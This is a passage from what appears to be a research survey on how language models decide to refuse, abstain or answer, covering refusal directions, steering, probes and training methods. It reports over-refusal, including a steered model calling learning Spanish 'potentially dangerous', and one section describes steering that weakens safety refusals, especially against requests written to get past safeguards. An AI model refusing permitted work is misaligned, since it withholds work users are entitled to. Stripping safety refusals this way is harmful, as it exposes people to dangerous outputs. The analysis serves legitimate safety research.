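For each kind of refusal, the researchers subtracted the average activation on the controls from the average on the refused prompts, at the last token before the reply. At the layer where the two directions were most alike, their cosine was between 0.70 and 0.79, which is very high for a space with thousands of dimensions. Son and colleagues also report that each direction, scaled to length 1, has a projection of 0.92 to 0.95 onto the line midway between them. This projection is always √((1 + *c*)/2) for a cosine of *c*,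 or 0.94 when *c* = 0.75, so it adds no new evidence.

The shared part may be little more than a commitment to decline. In the final layer, it promotes words such as "sorry" and "regret" and suppresses "yes" and "sure". But the directions were most alike between a quarter and halfway through the network, so the overlap probably isn't just preparation for the next word.

Probes trained on one kind of refusal and tested on the other were more accurate in one direction than the other. The table shows how accurately the probes told refused prompts from their controls, as a range across the six models. Chance is 50%.

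| Probe trained on | Accuracy on knowledge refusals | Accuracy on safety refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge refusals | 95–96% | 58–63% |
| Safety refusals | 80–86% | 82–86% |

A probe trained on safety refusals detected knowledge refusals about as well as safety refusals, but a probe trained on knowledge refusals did barely better than chance on safety refusals. Son and colleagues infer that safety refusals rely more heavily on the part the two kinds share. A simpler possible explanation is that the knowledge probe learned to detect invented names. Many of the unanswerable prompts name things that don't exist, so the probe could reach 96% this way, but detecting invented names wouldn't help with prompts about real targets.

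The two kinds of refusal differed mainly in the last layers. There, relative to each other, the knowledge direction favoured words such as "Based" and "presently", and the safety direction favoured "legal", "illegal" and "privacy". Son and colleagues therefore propose that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies the reason.

When the researchers steered the models by adding either direction, the models generally refused control prompts that they would otherwise have answered. The effect was large in the further-trained Llama model, moderate in Qwen and small in Gemma. To change the stated reason for refusing, the researchers added only the part of a direction that the other kind of refusal doesn't share. The knowledge part made replies cite missing or uncertain information more, and the safety part made them cite safety more. These two parts are exact opposites by construction,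 so adding one is the same as subtracting the other. The evidence that the stated reason changes comes from sample replies to one matched pair of prompts, so it isn't clear how reliably this works.

The overlap makes it plausible that steering a model towards "I don't know" would also make it refuse on safety grounds, and the reverse. But it doesn't show that both kinds of refusal involve expected failure. A direct test would measure the cosine similarity of the value axis and the welfare axis with the shared direction and with the knowledge part. A success signal that influenced only knowledge refusals should align with the knowledge part. If it aligned mainly with the shared direction, it would be hard to tell whether the signal meant that the model expected to fail or that it was about to decline.

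### The reason a refusal gives

Many directions can change how often a model refuses. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) studied eleven categories of refusal and non-compliance, including safety, unsupported requests and over-refusal. The categories had distinct directions, but steering along any of them gave nearly the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused. The welfare axis's effect on the refusal rate is therefore weak evidence of what the axis represents.

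The wording of refusals can be steered too, so the model might not expect to fail even if the punishment vector made it say "I don't have the ability to do that" instead of "that would be dangerous". *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) reports such steering in Gemma-2-9B, which refuses dangerous requests in the language of harm but tends to turn away questions about itself, such as "What is your system prompt?", with phrases like "as a language model".

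They took the difference in mean activations between harmful and neutral prompts and added it while the model processed questions about itself. The model still refused more than 80% of the time, but it used more safety-related phrases. These appeared 2.55 times per 100 tokens without steering, and 3.95, 7.11, 9.50 and 10.37 times at strengths of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. Adding random directions of equal size produced between 1.13 and 2.16. When asked to reveal its safety guidelines, the unsteered model introduced itself as Gemma, an AI assistant, while the steered model declined to provide information "that could be used to harm others".

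Steering the other way, by adding the self-reference direction to harmful requests, had a smaller effect. Phrases about being a language model rose from 0.21 to 2.75 per 100 tokens, compared with 0.22 when a random direction was added. Khindkar and Povarova describe the difference between the two effects as about tenfold, but the increases were 7.8 and 2.5, which is closer to threefold. They also counted different phrases for each effect, and the safety list includes "I cannot provide", which could appear in any kind of refusal.

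The researchers derived each direction from only ten prompts per category, and each point on the steering curve comes from ten more. They acknowledge that with so few examples in a space of 3,584 dimensions, some direction will always separate the categories perfectly. Only the steering results therefore count as evidence, and those come from one family of models, though a 2-billion-parameter Gemma gave a similar result.

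In a separate test on 50 harmless questions, activating features associated with harmful prompts made the model refuse eight, and activating features associated with questions about itself made it refuse seven. Activating random features caused no refusals in 150 attempts. In one reply, the model declined to explain how to learn Spanish, calling it "a complex and potentially dangerous endeavor". With the self-reference features, it replied that a language model can't personally learn. Neither reason was relevant to the request, so the reason a model gives for refusing is poor evidence that it expected to fail or detected danger.

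### Political questions

Political questions are a useful case because a model may avoid them even though they are neither dangerous nor hard to answer. Qwen3-8B's projections on the value axis were low for prompts such as "is palestine a country?" and high for narrow extraction tasks. The base model did not show this pattern. To measure the pattern, Jiang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 label real user prompts as political or not, and as open-ended or not. Political prompts were least common in the quarter of prompts with the highest projections. Open-ended prompts made up 54% of that quarter and 72% of the quarter with the lowest projections.

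Jiang and colleagues interpret this as lower confidence about political queries, acquired in post-training. The model may expect to fail at them, or it may have learned that answering them leads to disapproval. These explanations are the same if success means whatever training rewarded, because a reply that raters score poorly is then a failure. They differ if success means doing the task well. In that case, a model that expects to fail should also have low projections on harmless tasks it can't do, while a model that has learned to expect disapproval should have low projections on sensitive questions, even those it could easily answer.

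The low score for "Is Taiwan China?" is evidence for expected disapproval rather than expected failure, since describing the competing positions takes no great skill. But the lowest-scoring prompts also include the *Swan Lake* synopsis and requests for paragraphs about living in Austria and about Strathaven, a town in Scotland, and raters would have had little reason to punish replies to those. The lack of a clear goal explains these low projections better than expected failure or disapproval does. It may also explain part of the political result, because political questions are often open-ended.

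The flat result in the base model doesn't settle the question, because post-training teaches a model which answers people dislike and also teaches it to treat a prompt as a task. A better test would separate how political a request is from how open-ended it is, by comparing a request to extract a date from a passage about Taiwan with the same request for a passage about ballet. Researchers could also project the prompts onto the boundary axis, which Jiang and colleagues think reflects likely approval.

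Whether low value leads to refusal here is also unclear, because Jiang and colleagues measured projections, not refusals, and Qwen presumably writes a *Swan Lake* synopsis when asked. The best evidence that political refusals are a distinct kind comes from *Refusal Steering* (García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus, 2025), which removed the refusals of a larger model, Qwen3-Next-80B, on politically sensitive topics while its safety refusals remained. This makes a judgment of harm an unlikely cause of the political refusals, but either expected failure or expected disapproval could still explain them. It also suggests that the uniform trade-off Joad and colleagues found may not hold for every kind of refusal or every way of computing a direction.

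### Keeping the refusals that matter

When Miao and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B away from refusal on emotionally neutral requests, its refusal rate on harmless ones fell from 18.2% to 3.7%, compared with 14.1% for a random control. But stronger steering also made models comply with more harmful requests. Any method that reduces needless refusals has to preserve refusals of harmful requests, whether they are worded plainly or written to get past a model's safeguards.

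Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, tested for this with five steering methods on four models of at most 8 billion parameters. They derived the steering directions from 256 examples, including refusals of harmful requests so that steering would preserve those refusals. The table shows the results for the difference-in-means method. The first column of figures is the share of prompts from the hard part of OR-Bench that the model did not refuse. The other two are the safety scores a separate model gave to responses to harmful requests, where 100 is the safest.

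| Model | OR-Bench prompts not refused | Safety, plain requests | Safety, under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43% → 58% | 97 → 93 | 55 → 27 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 52% → 86% | 88 → 86 | 60 → 44 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64% → 95% | 95 → 87 | 92 → 77 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 35% → 54% | 92 → 96 | 60 → 44 |

Steering barely reduced safety on plain requests, but under pressure safety fell in all 20 combinations of model and method, by between 5 and 30 points. Goyal and Daumé report the larger Llama model's loss as 35% to 55% of its unsteered score. Three of the four models were already weak under pressure before steering.

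One of the methods removes from the steering direction whatever it shares with the direction for genuine refusals. Safety on plainly harmful requests stayed within three points of the original or improved, but safety under pressure still fell by 9 to 25 points. This is probably because disguised harmful requests have activations close to those of harmless requests, so steering the model to answer more harmless-looking requests also makes it more willing to answer the disguised ones. Goyal and Daumé chose the steering strength by comparing compliance on harmless and plainly harmful requests, so their tuning would not have revealed the problem.

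Goyal and Daumé did not test the value axis or the welfare axis, but there is little reason to expect either to be safer. Neither direction came from examples of harmful requests. If a higher success signal makes a model more willing to attempt any request, it would also make the model more willing to attempt requests it should refuse. Goyal and Daumé's tests would show whether this happens if researchers ran them at the steering strength that reduced over-refusal.

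## Steering the choice between answering and saying "I don't know"

When a model doesn't know a fact, it can abstain or make up an answer. Anything that makes a model answer more often will therefore also make it hallucinate more, unless it mainly affects questions the model can answer. If a success signal governs this choice, lowering the signal should turn answers into "I don't know", and raising it should turn "I don't know" into answers. Lowering it would make the model more honest only if the answers that disappear were mostly wrong.

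A model should not answer a question when it has no basis for an answer, which can happen for different reasons. The answer may not be known to anyone, such as who will win an election in 2060. It may be missing from the text the model was given, such as when a passage about Norman architecture doesn't mention what came after Early Gothic. Or the model may never have learned it, such as a minor footballer's birthday. Only the last reason depends on what the particular model has learned, so a signal that detects the first two kinds of question may not help catch a wrong birthday.

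The internal signals for different kinds of abstention overlap. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) built separate directions for ambiguous questions, gaps in the model's knowledge, and requests that conflict with human values, using pairs of prompts that differ only in the detail that calls for abstention. Steering along one direction also changed the other kinds of abstention, so the directions share a component, much like the knowledge and safety refusals that Son and colleagues compared.

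### Counting what abstention costs

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 60 of them correctly, and steering then makes it abstain on 30. Selective steering might remove 20 wrong answers and 10 right ones. Random abstention would remove 12 wrong answers and 18 right ones, because 40% of the original answers were wrong.

| | No abstention | Selective steering | Random abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
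| Right answers | 60 | 50 | 42 |
| Wrong answers | 40 | 20 | 28 |
| Abstentions | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Coverage | 100% | 70% | 70% |
| Accuracy on answered questions | 60% | 71% | 60% |
| Hallucination rate | 100% | 40% | 48% |
| Right minus wrong | 20 | 30 | 14 |

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model doesn't answer correctly. It is 20 / (20 + 30) = 40% for selective steering and 28 / (28 + 30) = 48% for random abstention. The two rates are close, and both are far below 100%, even though random abstention loses 18 right answers and leaves the model no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. A lower hallucination rate alone is therefore weak evidence that the model has improved at this. Since coverage is the same in both cases, the two methods can be compared by their accuracy on the answered questions.

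Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If each wrong answer loses *c* points, selective steering gives up 10 points and saves 20*c*, so it raises the score when *c* is above 0.5. Random abstention gives up 18 points and saves 12*c*, so it raises the score only when *c* is above 1.5. But by the threshold rule, a model with a 60% chance of being right on every question should answer none of them when *c* is that high, so abstaining on everything would be better than abstaining at random.

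A written instruction can have much the same effect as random abstention. *Dr. No* (2026) tested an instruction not to guess or hallucinate on models that answer questions about images. The instruction raised the average score on a benchmark that includes unanswerable questions, but the gain appeared to come from general caution, and the models also abstained more on questions they could have answered.

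### A default of "can't answer"

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku for choosing between answering and abstaining. A "can't answer" circuit is active by default when someone asks a question. Features that respond to familiar people and things suppress this circuit, which lets the model answer. If the question is about an unfamiliar name, the circuit stays active and the model abstains.

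The circuit misfires when the model recognises a name but hasn't learned the fact requested. If someone asks for the title of a paper by a well-known scientist, recognising the scientist turns off the default, and the model then has to produce a title whether or not it has learned one. A question about an invented scientist would have been safer, because the default would have stayed on. Familiarity is a crude signal of success, since having heard of someone is only loosely related to knowing a particular fact about them.

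*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2025) provides causal evidence for a similar mechanism in Gemma 2. The researchers tested basketball players, films, cities and songs, and found features that distinguish entities the model knows about from those it doesn't. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Steering these features could make the chat model decline questions about entities it knew, or invent facts about entities it would otherwise have declined to discuss. The researchers had extracted the features using the base model, so chat training seems to have repurposed an existing mechanism.

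#### Steering within the normal range

Strongly steering a feature can change a model's behavior even if the model does not rely on that feature in normal use. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested this on the published features in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. They first repeated the original steering, which adds a vector about twice as long as the activation. This raised abstention on 400 questions about unknown entities from 33% to 79%.

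They then changed the unknown-entity feature at only the last token of the entity's name. Setting it near the top of its normal range raised abstention by 1.5 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Setting it to the value reached by the original steering, which was higher than any they saw without steering, raised abstention by 12 points. Most of the effect at this token therefore came from pushing the feature above its normal range.

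In their other test, Che and Li swapped feature values between matched questions. Gemma abstained 28 points more often on questions about unknown entities than on matching questions about known ones. If a feature were responsible for this gap, copying its value from an unknown-entity question into the matching known-entity question should make the model abstain there too, and copying the value the other way should make it answer. Che and Li also swapped values along difference-in-means directions in both Gemma and Llama-3.1-8B. Llama's gap was 45 points. The table shows how much of the gap each swap accounted for.

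| Signal exchanged | Added to known-entity questions | Removed from unknown-entity questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, unknown-entity feature | 12% | 7% |
| Gemma, known-entity feature | 5% | 20% |
| Gemma, difference in means | 27% | 61% |
| Llama, difference in means | 89% | 7% |

None of the four single-feature effects was clearly different from zero. The difference-in-means directions had clearer effects, but the pattern in Llama was the opposite of that in Gemma. In Llama, adding the direction produced nearly all the extra abstention, but removing it made almost no difference. Other parts of the model may carry the same information and compensate when the direction is removed. In Gemma, removing the direction had a larger effect, but adding it alone didn't cause much abstention.

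These tests may understate how much the models use the signals, because they changed only one token at one layer. Che and Li report that removing a refusal direction at one token and layer lowered refusals of instructions by 6 points, while removing it everywhere lowered them by 45. Even so, the tests' results count against the idea that one "known entity" switch controls abstention.

The known-entity feature doesn't seem to supply the facts either. Across 500 pairs of questions, Gemma was 11.2 points more accurate when the question used a common name, such as "Battlefield Play4Free", than when it used a rare one, such as "BFP4F". Copying the whole activation from the common name into the question with the rare one recovered 10.6 of those points, but copying only the known-entity feature lowered accuracy by 0.2 points.

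### Models that are free to abstain

Familiarity is at best a rough guide to whether an answer will be right. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) studied confidence in the answer itself in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions, which they had converted to multiple choice with four options. They measured the model's confidence as the probability it gave its chosen option, rescaled using separate questions to match how often it was right. Then they asked the same questions again with a fifth option, to abstain.

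Confidence in the first round predicted abstention in the second, with an effect about ten times as large as that of question difficulty or any other predictor tested. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%, and raising confidence by 10 points lowered its chance of abstaining by about 12 points. Because the first round had no abstention option, the confidence score could not simply be measuring a decision to abstain.

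The prompt in the second round warned that some questions might have no correct option and told the model that it was "better to be safe than sorry". In fact, every question had a correct option. Some of the abstentions may therefore have meant "none of the above" rather than "I don't know".

Kumaran and colleagues then steered Gemma 3 27B using a direction built from 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence questions. Because Gemma had answered all 50 correctly, the direction can't simply separate right answers from wrong ones. On 500 other questions, Gemma abstained 28% of the time without steering. The strongest push towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest push towards high confidence lowered it to 7%.

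Steering clearly controls how often Gemma abstains. We can use the accounting above to check whether it abstains on the right questions. We calculated the counts for Gemma and all the hallucination rates in this table from the percentages that Kumaran and colleagues report.

| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy on answered | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no option to abstain | 63.7 | 36.3 | 0 | 63.7% | 100% |
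| GPT-4o, free to abstain | 30.0 | 13.4 | 56.6 | 69.1% | 19% |
| Gemma, confidence raised | 49.9 | 43.1 | 7.0 | 53.7% | 86% |
| Gemma, confidence lowered | 19.8 | 13.7 | 66.5 | 59.2% | 17% |

Moving Gemma from high to low confidence cut its hallucination rate from 86% to 17%, but for every 100 questions it removed about 30 right answers along with 29 wrong ones. Dropping the same number of answers at random would have removed 32 right and 28 wrong, so steering was only slightly better than chance at picking out the errors. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer gains, Gemma's net score fell from 6.8 to 6.1.

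The probability Gemma gave its chosen option predicted whether it was right with an AUROC of only 0.62, and a probe on its activations reached 0.59. A steering method that relies on such a weak signal cannot be very selective.

GPT-4o's confidence was a much better signal, predicting correctness with an AUROC of 0.90, but the model still used it poorly when choosing which questions to answer. It answered 43% of the questions and got 69% of those right. If it had answered the 43% on which it was most confident, it should have got about 94% right, assuming the confidence scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. Compared with answering everything, GPT-4o's abstentions avoided 23 wrong answers per 100 questions but lost about 34 right ones. Confidence was the best predictor of abstention that the researchers found, but most of the variation in abstention had other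 causes.

#### How far confidence explains the effect

Kumaran and colleagues estimate that 67% of the steering effect came from a shift in confidence away from abstaining and towards the real options, and 26% from a change in how Gemma turned confidence into a decision. They take this as evidence that confidence drives abstention, but their measure of the shift includes the probability of the abstention option. Gemma always chose the most probable option, so a fall in the probability of abstaining is almost the same thing as the decision not to abstain, rather than a cause of it.

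The direction has a similar problem, because the researchers built it by ranking questions by the gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in abstaining. It will therefore partly encode the tendency to abstain, even if it encodes no estimate of success. The first-round results from GPT-4o are better evidence that confidence plays a role, although they are only correlations.

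In all four models that the researchers analysed, the confidence a model stated in words predicted abstention even after they accounted for the probability of the chosen option. Stated confidence was worse at predicting whether the answer was right. Models therefore abstain partly because of a self-assessment that adds little information about their errors. The researchers left out a fifth model, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, because it abstained on only 4% of questions. Their claim that models use confidence in this way therefore applies to models that abstain reasonably often.

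#### Telling a model when to abstain

In the last experiment, the prompt told the models to answer only if their confidence was above a stated threshold. Kalai and colleagues similarly propose that tests state the threshold in their instructions. As the threshold rose, GPT-4o abstained more and was more accurate on the questions it answered.

It did not follow the threshold exactly. When its confidence was 80%, it should have answered at any threshold below 80%, but according to the fitted model it was already abstaining half the time at a threshold of 46%. With the original instructions, Gemma abstained too rarely, on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers tried 20 rewordings and used one that made it abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. Stating a threshold can evidently change behaviour, but different models respond differently to the same threshold.

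### Uncertain errors and confident ones

Some wrong answers are much easier to turn into abstentions than others. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, sorted errors by how consistently a model repeated them. They used 4,000 questions from PopQA, a set of factual questions about entities, to test three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, and allowed "I don't know" as an answer. For each question, they took the model's most likely answer and five random samples.

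When none of the six answers was correct, they called the error uncertain if the model repeated its main answer in at most two of the samples, and confident if it did so in at least four. For example, a model makes an uncertain error if it names five different directors for a film, and a confident one if it names the same wrong director every time.

Their "unknown" direction is the average activation on questions where none of the six answers was correct, minus the average on questions where at least one was. They steered along it and along a random direction, at strengths that disturbed the models' predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. The table shows how the share of questions each model abstained on changed.

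| Change in abstention (points) | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 9B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain errors | +44 | +30 | +18 |
| Confident errors | +5 | +4 | +2 |
| Right answers | +7 | +3 | +1 |
| Uncertain errors, random direction | +7 | +9 | +1 |

This steering was far more selective than the steering of Gemma 3 27B. In Gemma 3 12B, it turned about 70 uncertain and confident errors into abstentions while losing five right answers. In all three models, the "unknown" direction affected uncertain errors much more than the random direction did.

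Steering turned confident errors into abstentions about as rarely as it did right answers. In Llama, right answers were slightly more likely than confident errors to become abstentions. Confident errors are the ones that matter most to users, because asking again gives the same answer and so no warning. They are also common, and Gemma made 576 of them compared with 328 uncertain errors.

Steering with the random direction also affected uncertain errors more than confident ones, and the difference grew at higher strengths. Almost any disturbance seems to change uncertain answers. That steering with the "unknown" direction mostly removes uncertain errors is therefore weak evidence that this direction represents the model's knowledge. However, the "unknown" direction produces many more abstentions than the random one for the same amount of disruption.

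The direction's limits may come from how Sadeghi and Becker built it. The model had already abstained on between 68% and 92% of the questions with no correct answer, so the direction mostly separates questions the model would decline from questions it would get right. Uncertain errors probably lie close to the boundary between those groups, while confident errors resemble right answers in the model's internal state.

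They also checked whether steering could bring out knowledge the model already had, using questions where the model's main answer was wrong but at least one sampled answer was right. Steering towards "unknown" corrected 11% of these in Llama, 3% in Qwen and 3% in Gemma, while steering in the random direction corrected 6%, 6% and 9%. There were only 33 to 71 such questions per model, but the results don't suggest that steering helps a model recall the fact.

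#### Steering only when a probe predicts failure

Constant steering affects every question, including those the model would get right. An alternative is to steer only when a probe predicts that the model has no correct answer. At the same strength, this reduced the share of right answers lost in Llama from 7% to 2%, but kept only 65% of the extra abstentions on uncertain errors. When Sadeghi and Becker compared the two methods at settings that lost equally many right answers, using the probe was better in all three models. The advantage was large in Qwen (25 points with the probe against 12 without) and small in Llama (29 against 25) and Gemma (17 against 15).

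The entropy of the answer's first token, a simple measure of uncertainty, separated uncertain errors from confident ones about as well as the probe did. Using entropy to decide when to steer met the researchers' standard in only one of the three models, Llama, and using the probe met it only in Qwen. For this task, then, a probe is not clearly better than the model's output probabilities.

The direction that works best for a probe may steer poorly. In tests on the truth of statements, steering with the most accurate probe's direction changed the models' preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as steering with the difference in means, at the same level of disruption. For "unknown", the two directions steered about equally well in Qwen and Gemma, but the probe's direction was weaker in Llama.

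Similar tests would be useful for the functional welfare axis. *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* reports that steering with the punishment vector induces uncertainty, but the model could simply be less certain of every answer, right or wrong. Sorting the questions into right answers, uncertain errors and confident errors would show whether the vector increases doubt mainly about wrong answers.

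### Detecting an unanswerable question without abstaining

A model can also try to answer an unanswerable question even when its activations contain good information about whether it is answerable. In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, Lavi, Milo and Geva (2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on four datasets of questions about a supplied passage that may not contain the answer. With an ordinary prompt, the models abstained on 8–69% of the unanswerable questions, depending on the dataset. Instructing them to abstain when necessary raised the range to 33–89%.

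The researchers computed the difference in the model's mean activations between unanswerable and answerable questions at many layers and tokens. They kept the direction that most increased the probability of the reply "unanswerable" when they added it to the activations. Projections onto this direction identified, on average, 84% of the unanswerable questions in Llama and 82% in Gemma when the test questions came from the dataset used to build it. A standard probe did slightly better, at 87% and 86%.

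The direction worked much better than the probe on new datasets, where the share of unanswerable questions it identified fell by 7 points on average, compared with 30 for the probe. This suggests the probe had relied more on peculiarities of the dataset it learned from. The direction also worked on questions that are unanswerable for other reasons, such as being a matter of opinion.

Adding the direction strongly enough made the models abstain in 96% of cases, and removing it pushed them to answer even when the passage was insufficient. This is good evidence that the direction controls abstention, but it doesn't show that the control is selective. Half the questions in the datasets were answerable. If the 96% applies to an even mix like this, the models must have abstained on at least 92% of the answerable questions.

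#### A wide gap in one Llama model

The gap between detection and behaviour was especially wide in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on SelfAware, a set of 3,369 questions. About 30% are unanswerable because they are subjective, hypothetical, about the future or contradictory. A probe on the model's activations distinguished the unanswerable questions from the answerable ones with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each group) of 97.4%. Yet the model abstained on only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions and 27.4% of the answerable ones, so its abstentions were no better than random.

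The direction did not predict which unanswerable questions the model would decline, at least not in the expected way. On average, those it answered lay slightly further towards the unanswerable side than those it declined.

This result calls for caution, partly because it comes from a single small model. A 3-billion-parameter model classified which replies counted as abstentions, and a human checked only 15 of those classifications. The experiment didn't involve steering, so it can't show whether the signal influences abstention. The probe's test questions also came from the same collection as its training questions, and hypothetical or subjective questions may be easy to recognise from their wording. Finally, a reply to a subjective question isn't necessarily a hallucination. Discussing both sides of a matter of opinion is reasonable, but here it would count as a failure to abstain.

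#### Why the signal may arrive too late

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the cause of this gap in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They measured a model's leaning just before it begins its reply:

Δ = (highest score of any token that starts an answer) − (highest score of any token that starts an abstention)

When Δ is at least zero, the model leans towards answering. The sign of Δ matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases. Δ separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it was still at least zero for about 30% of the unanswerable ones.

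The final activation is the sum of the outputs of the model's components, so Δ splits into a contribution from each one. To find the components that matter, the researchers attached an adjustable gate to each and trained the gates to raise Δ on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They did this once with pressure to close the gates and once with pressure to open them. Components whose gates stayed open despite the pressure to close them promote answering, and those whose gates stayed closed despite the pressure to open them promote abstention. In a typical model, about 5% of components fell into either group.

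The components that promote answering tended to come in earlier layers, while those that promote abstention came later and were often too weak to reverse the decision. This seems to conflict with the circuit in Claude, where the default is not to answer and familiarity overrides it, but both accounts could be right because they concern different models and questions. An unanswerable question can be about very familiar things, in which case familiarity would switch off the default early and only the later components could prevent an answer.

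If the late components are too weak, making them stronger should help. Nguyen and colleagues multiplied their outputs by up to three, then did the same for the components that promote answering. Their results imply the following rates of abstention:

| Components strengthened | On unanswerable questions | On answerable questions | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.4% | 32.0% | 38.4 |
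| Those that promote abstention | 80.3% | 41.5% | 38.8 |
| Those that promote answering | 58.2% | 21.0% | 37.2 |

Strengthening the abstention components made the models more cautious on both kinds of question by nearly the same amount. In effect, it raised their threshold for answering without making them better at telling the two kinds apart.

Using the components to decide whether to answer worked much better than strengthening them. The researchers trained a small neural network to make this decision from each component's contribution to Δ. The share of correct decisions rose from 69% to 81%, and abstentions on answerable questions fell from 32% to 13%. The same kind of network, using an equal number of other components chosen at random, stayed at 69%. However, an existing detector that uses whole activations reached 79%, so using the circuit improved on it by only about two percentage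 points.

The trained network can do better than steering because it weighs the components differently for each question, while steering makes the same adjustment for every question. But Nguyen and colleagues tested only whether the network could tell if a question was answerable, not whether it could tell if the model's answer would be right. The question about A. A. Milne's birth year that the Mistral model got wrong is answerable, so even a network that always identified answerable questions correctly would not stop the model from giving the wrong year.

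## Training a model to act on its own forecast

Training changes the model's weights, so its effects last, whereas steering works only while someone applies it. Researchers have tried training four things: the link between the success signal and behaviour, the forecast itself, the confidence a model states, and, with a reading of the model's internal state as the reward, the text it writes. Each approach might make the model more honest or only more cautious.

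### The link between signal and behaviour

In *Hallucination Reduction with CASAL*, Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) used a three-step method to train the weights of a single layer to reproduce the effect of steering.

1. Ask the model each question ten times. Label the question "known" if at least seven answers are right and "unknown" if at least seven are wrong, and drop the rest.
2. At a chosen layer, average the activations for the known questions and for the unknown ones, and take the difference in means. Then set a target for every question by moving its activation further in the direction of its own group.
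3. Retrain one part of that layer until its output is close to the targets, and put the new weights back into the model.

If *k* and *u* are the two averages and α is the steering strength, the target is *h* + α(*k* − *u*) for a known question and *h* + α(*u* − *k*) for an unknown one. With α = 1, the average targets for known and unknown questions are three times as far apart as *k* and *u*. The retrained layer has to determine the direction from the activation it receives, whereas constant steering would push every question the same way. The layer can do this only where those activations already differ between known and unknown questions, so CASAL mostly uses information the model already had.

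The hallucination rate here is the share of *unknown* questions that the model answers incorrectly instead of abstaining. Artificial Analysis defines the rate differently. The table shows results on questions left out of training. The first two rows are for text models, and the third is for a model that answers questions about pictures of food.

| Test questions | Hallucination rate, unknown | Refusal rate, known | Accuracy, known |
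|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 74% → 23% | 18% → 19% | 91% → 84% |
| TriviaQA (web) | 51% → 32% | 8% → 12% | 96% → 90% |
| WorldCuisines | 72% → 33% | 14% → 25% | 77% → 90% |

On PopQA, wrong answers to unknown questions dropped by 51 points, while refusals of known questions rose by only one point. A general increase in caution would have raised refusals of known questions more.

CASAL training seems to have caused errors on some questions the model used to get right, which is hard to reconcile with the conclusion of Yang and colleagues that CASAL doesn't degrade performance on known questions. Refusals and accuracy on known questions sometimes add up to more than 100%, so accuracy presumably covers only the questions the model answered. If so, the share of known PopQA questions the model answered correctly fell from about 75% to 68%, and the share it answered incorrectly rose from about 7%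 to 13%. The picture model's refusals of known questions nearly doubled, but by the same calculation its right answers stayed at about two thirds and its wrong ones fell from 20% to 7%, so the extra refusals mostly replaced mistakes.

With 640 training examples, CASAL matched or beat two standard methods, supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation, that used 12,800. It hardly changed scores on general benchmarks. However, preference optimisation kept more of the accuracy on PopQA questions the model already knew how to answer, at 90%.

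The evidence that the training transfers to a new dataset is weaker. After the model was trained on TriviaQA, its hallucination rate on EntityQA reportedly fell from 50.74% to 11.72%. But the paper's starting hallucination rate and accuracy for EntityQA match those for the TriviaQA web questions to two decimal places, and another of its tables gives a different EntityQA accuracy. The starting figures may be a copying error, in which case the size of the fall is unknown.

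Yang and colleagues also compared CASAL with adding a steering vector at run time. Both methods reduced hallucination, but steering at late layers cut accuracy on known questions from about 90% to about 10%. It would be fairer to compare CASAL with the method Sadeghi and Becker used, which steers only when a probe predicts failure.

Some of the printed replies both abstain and hallucinate, which the rates can hide. When asked ten times for the genre of the song "I Wanna Be A Hippy", the trained Llama model mostly replied that it had no information or asked for more context, but three of the replies credited the song to Technotronic instead of Technohead. A score that assigns each reply to one category will miss either the abstention or the false claim. Many of the abstentions also said "I couldn't find any information", which implies that the model had searched for some.

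### The forecast itself

CASAL leaves the quality of the forecast about the same. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) tried to improve it directly by training ten small open-weight models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how likely they were to get it right. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test questions always came from categories not used in training.

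The training target was the model's accuracy on each question, meaning the probability it gives to the correct option. The researchers could calculate this exactly because the questions were multiple choice. They added a linear probe at the end of the network and small trainable adjustments to the model's weights, and trained both to minimise the gap between the forecast and that accuracy.

Before training, the models' stated confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04. After training, the probe's forecast had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy. Some of this improvement probably comes from reading activations instead of stated confidence, rather than from training the model. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that probes on unchanged models can predict success quite well, so a probe on the model before training would have been a better baseline.

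The more important finding concerns what the forecast follows. Yax and colleagues compared it with the model's output consistency, which measures how concentrated its answers are:

consistency = 1 − H / ln M

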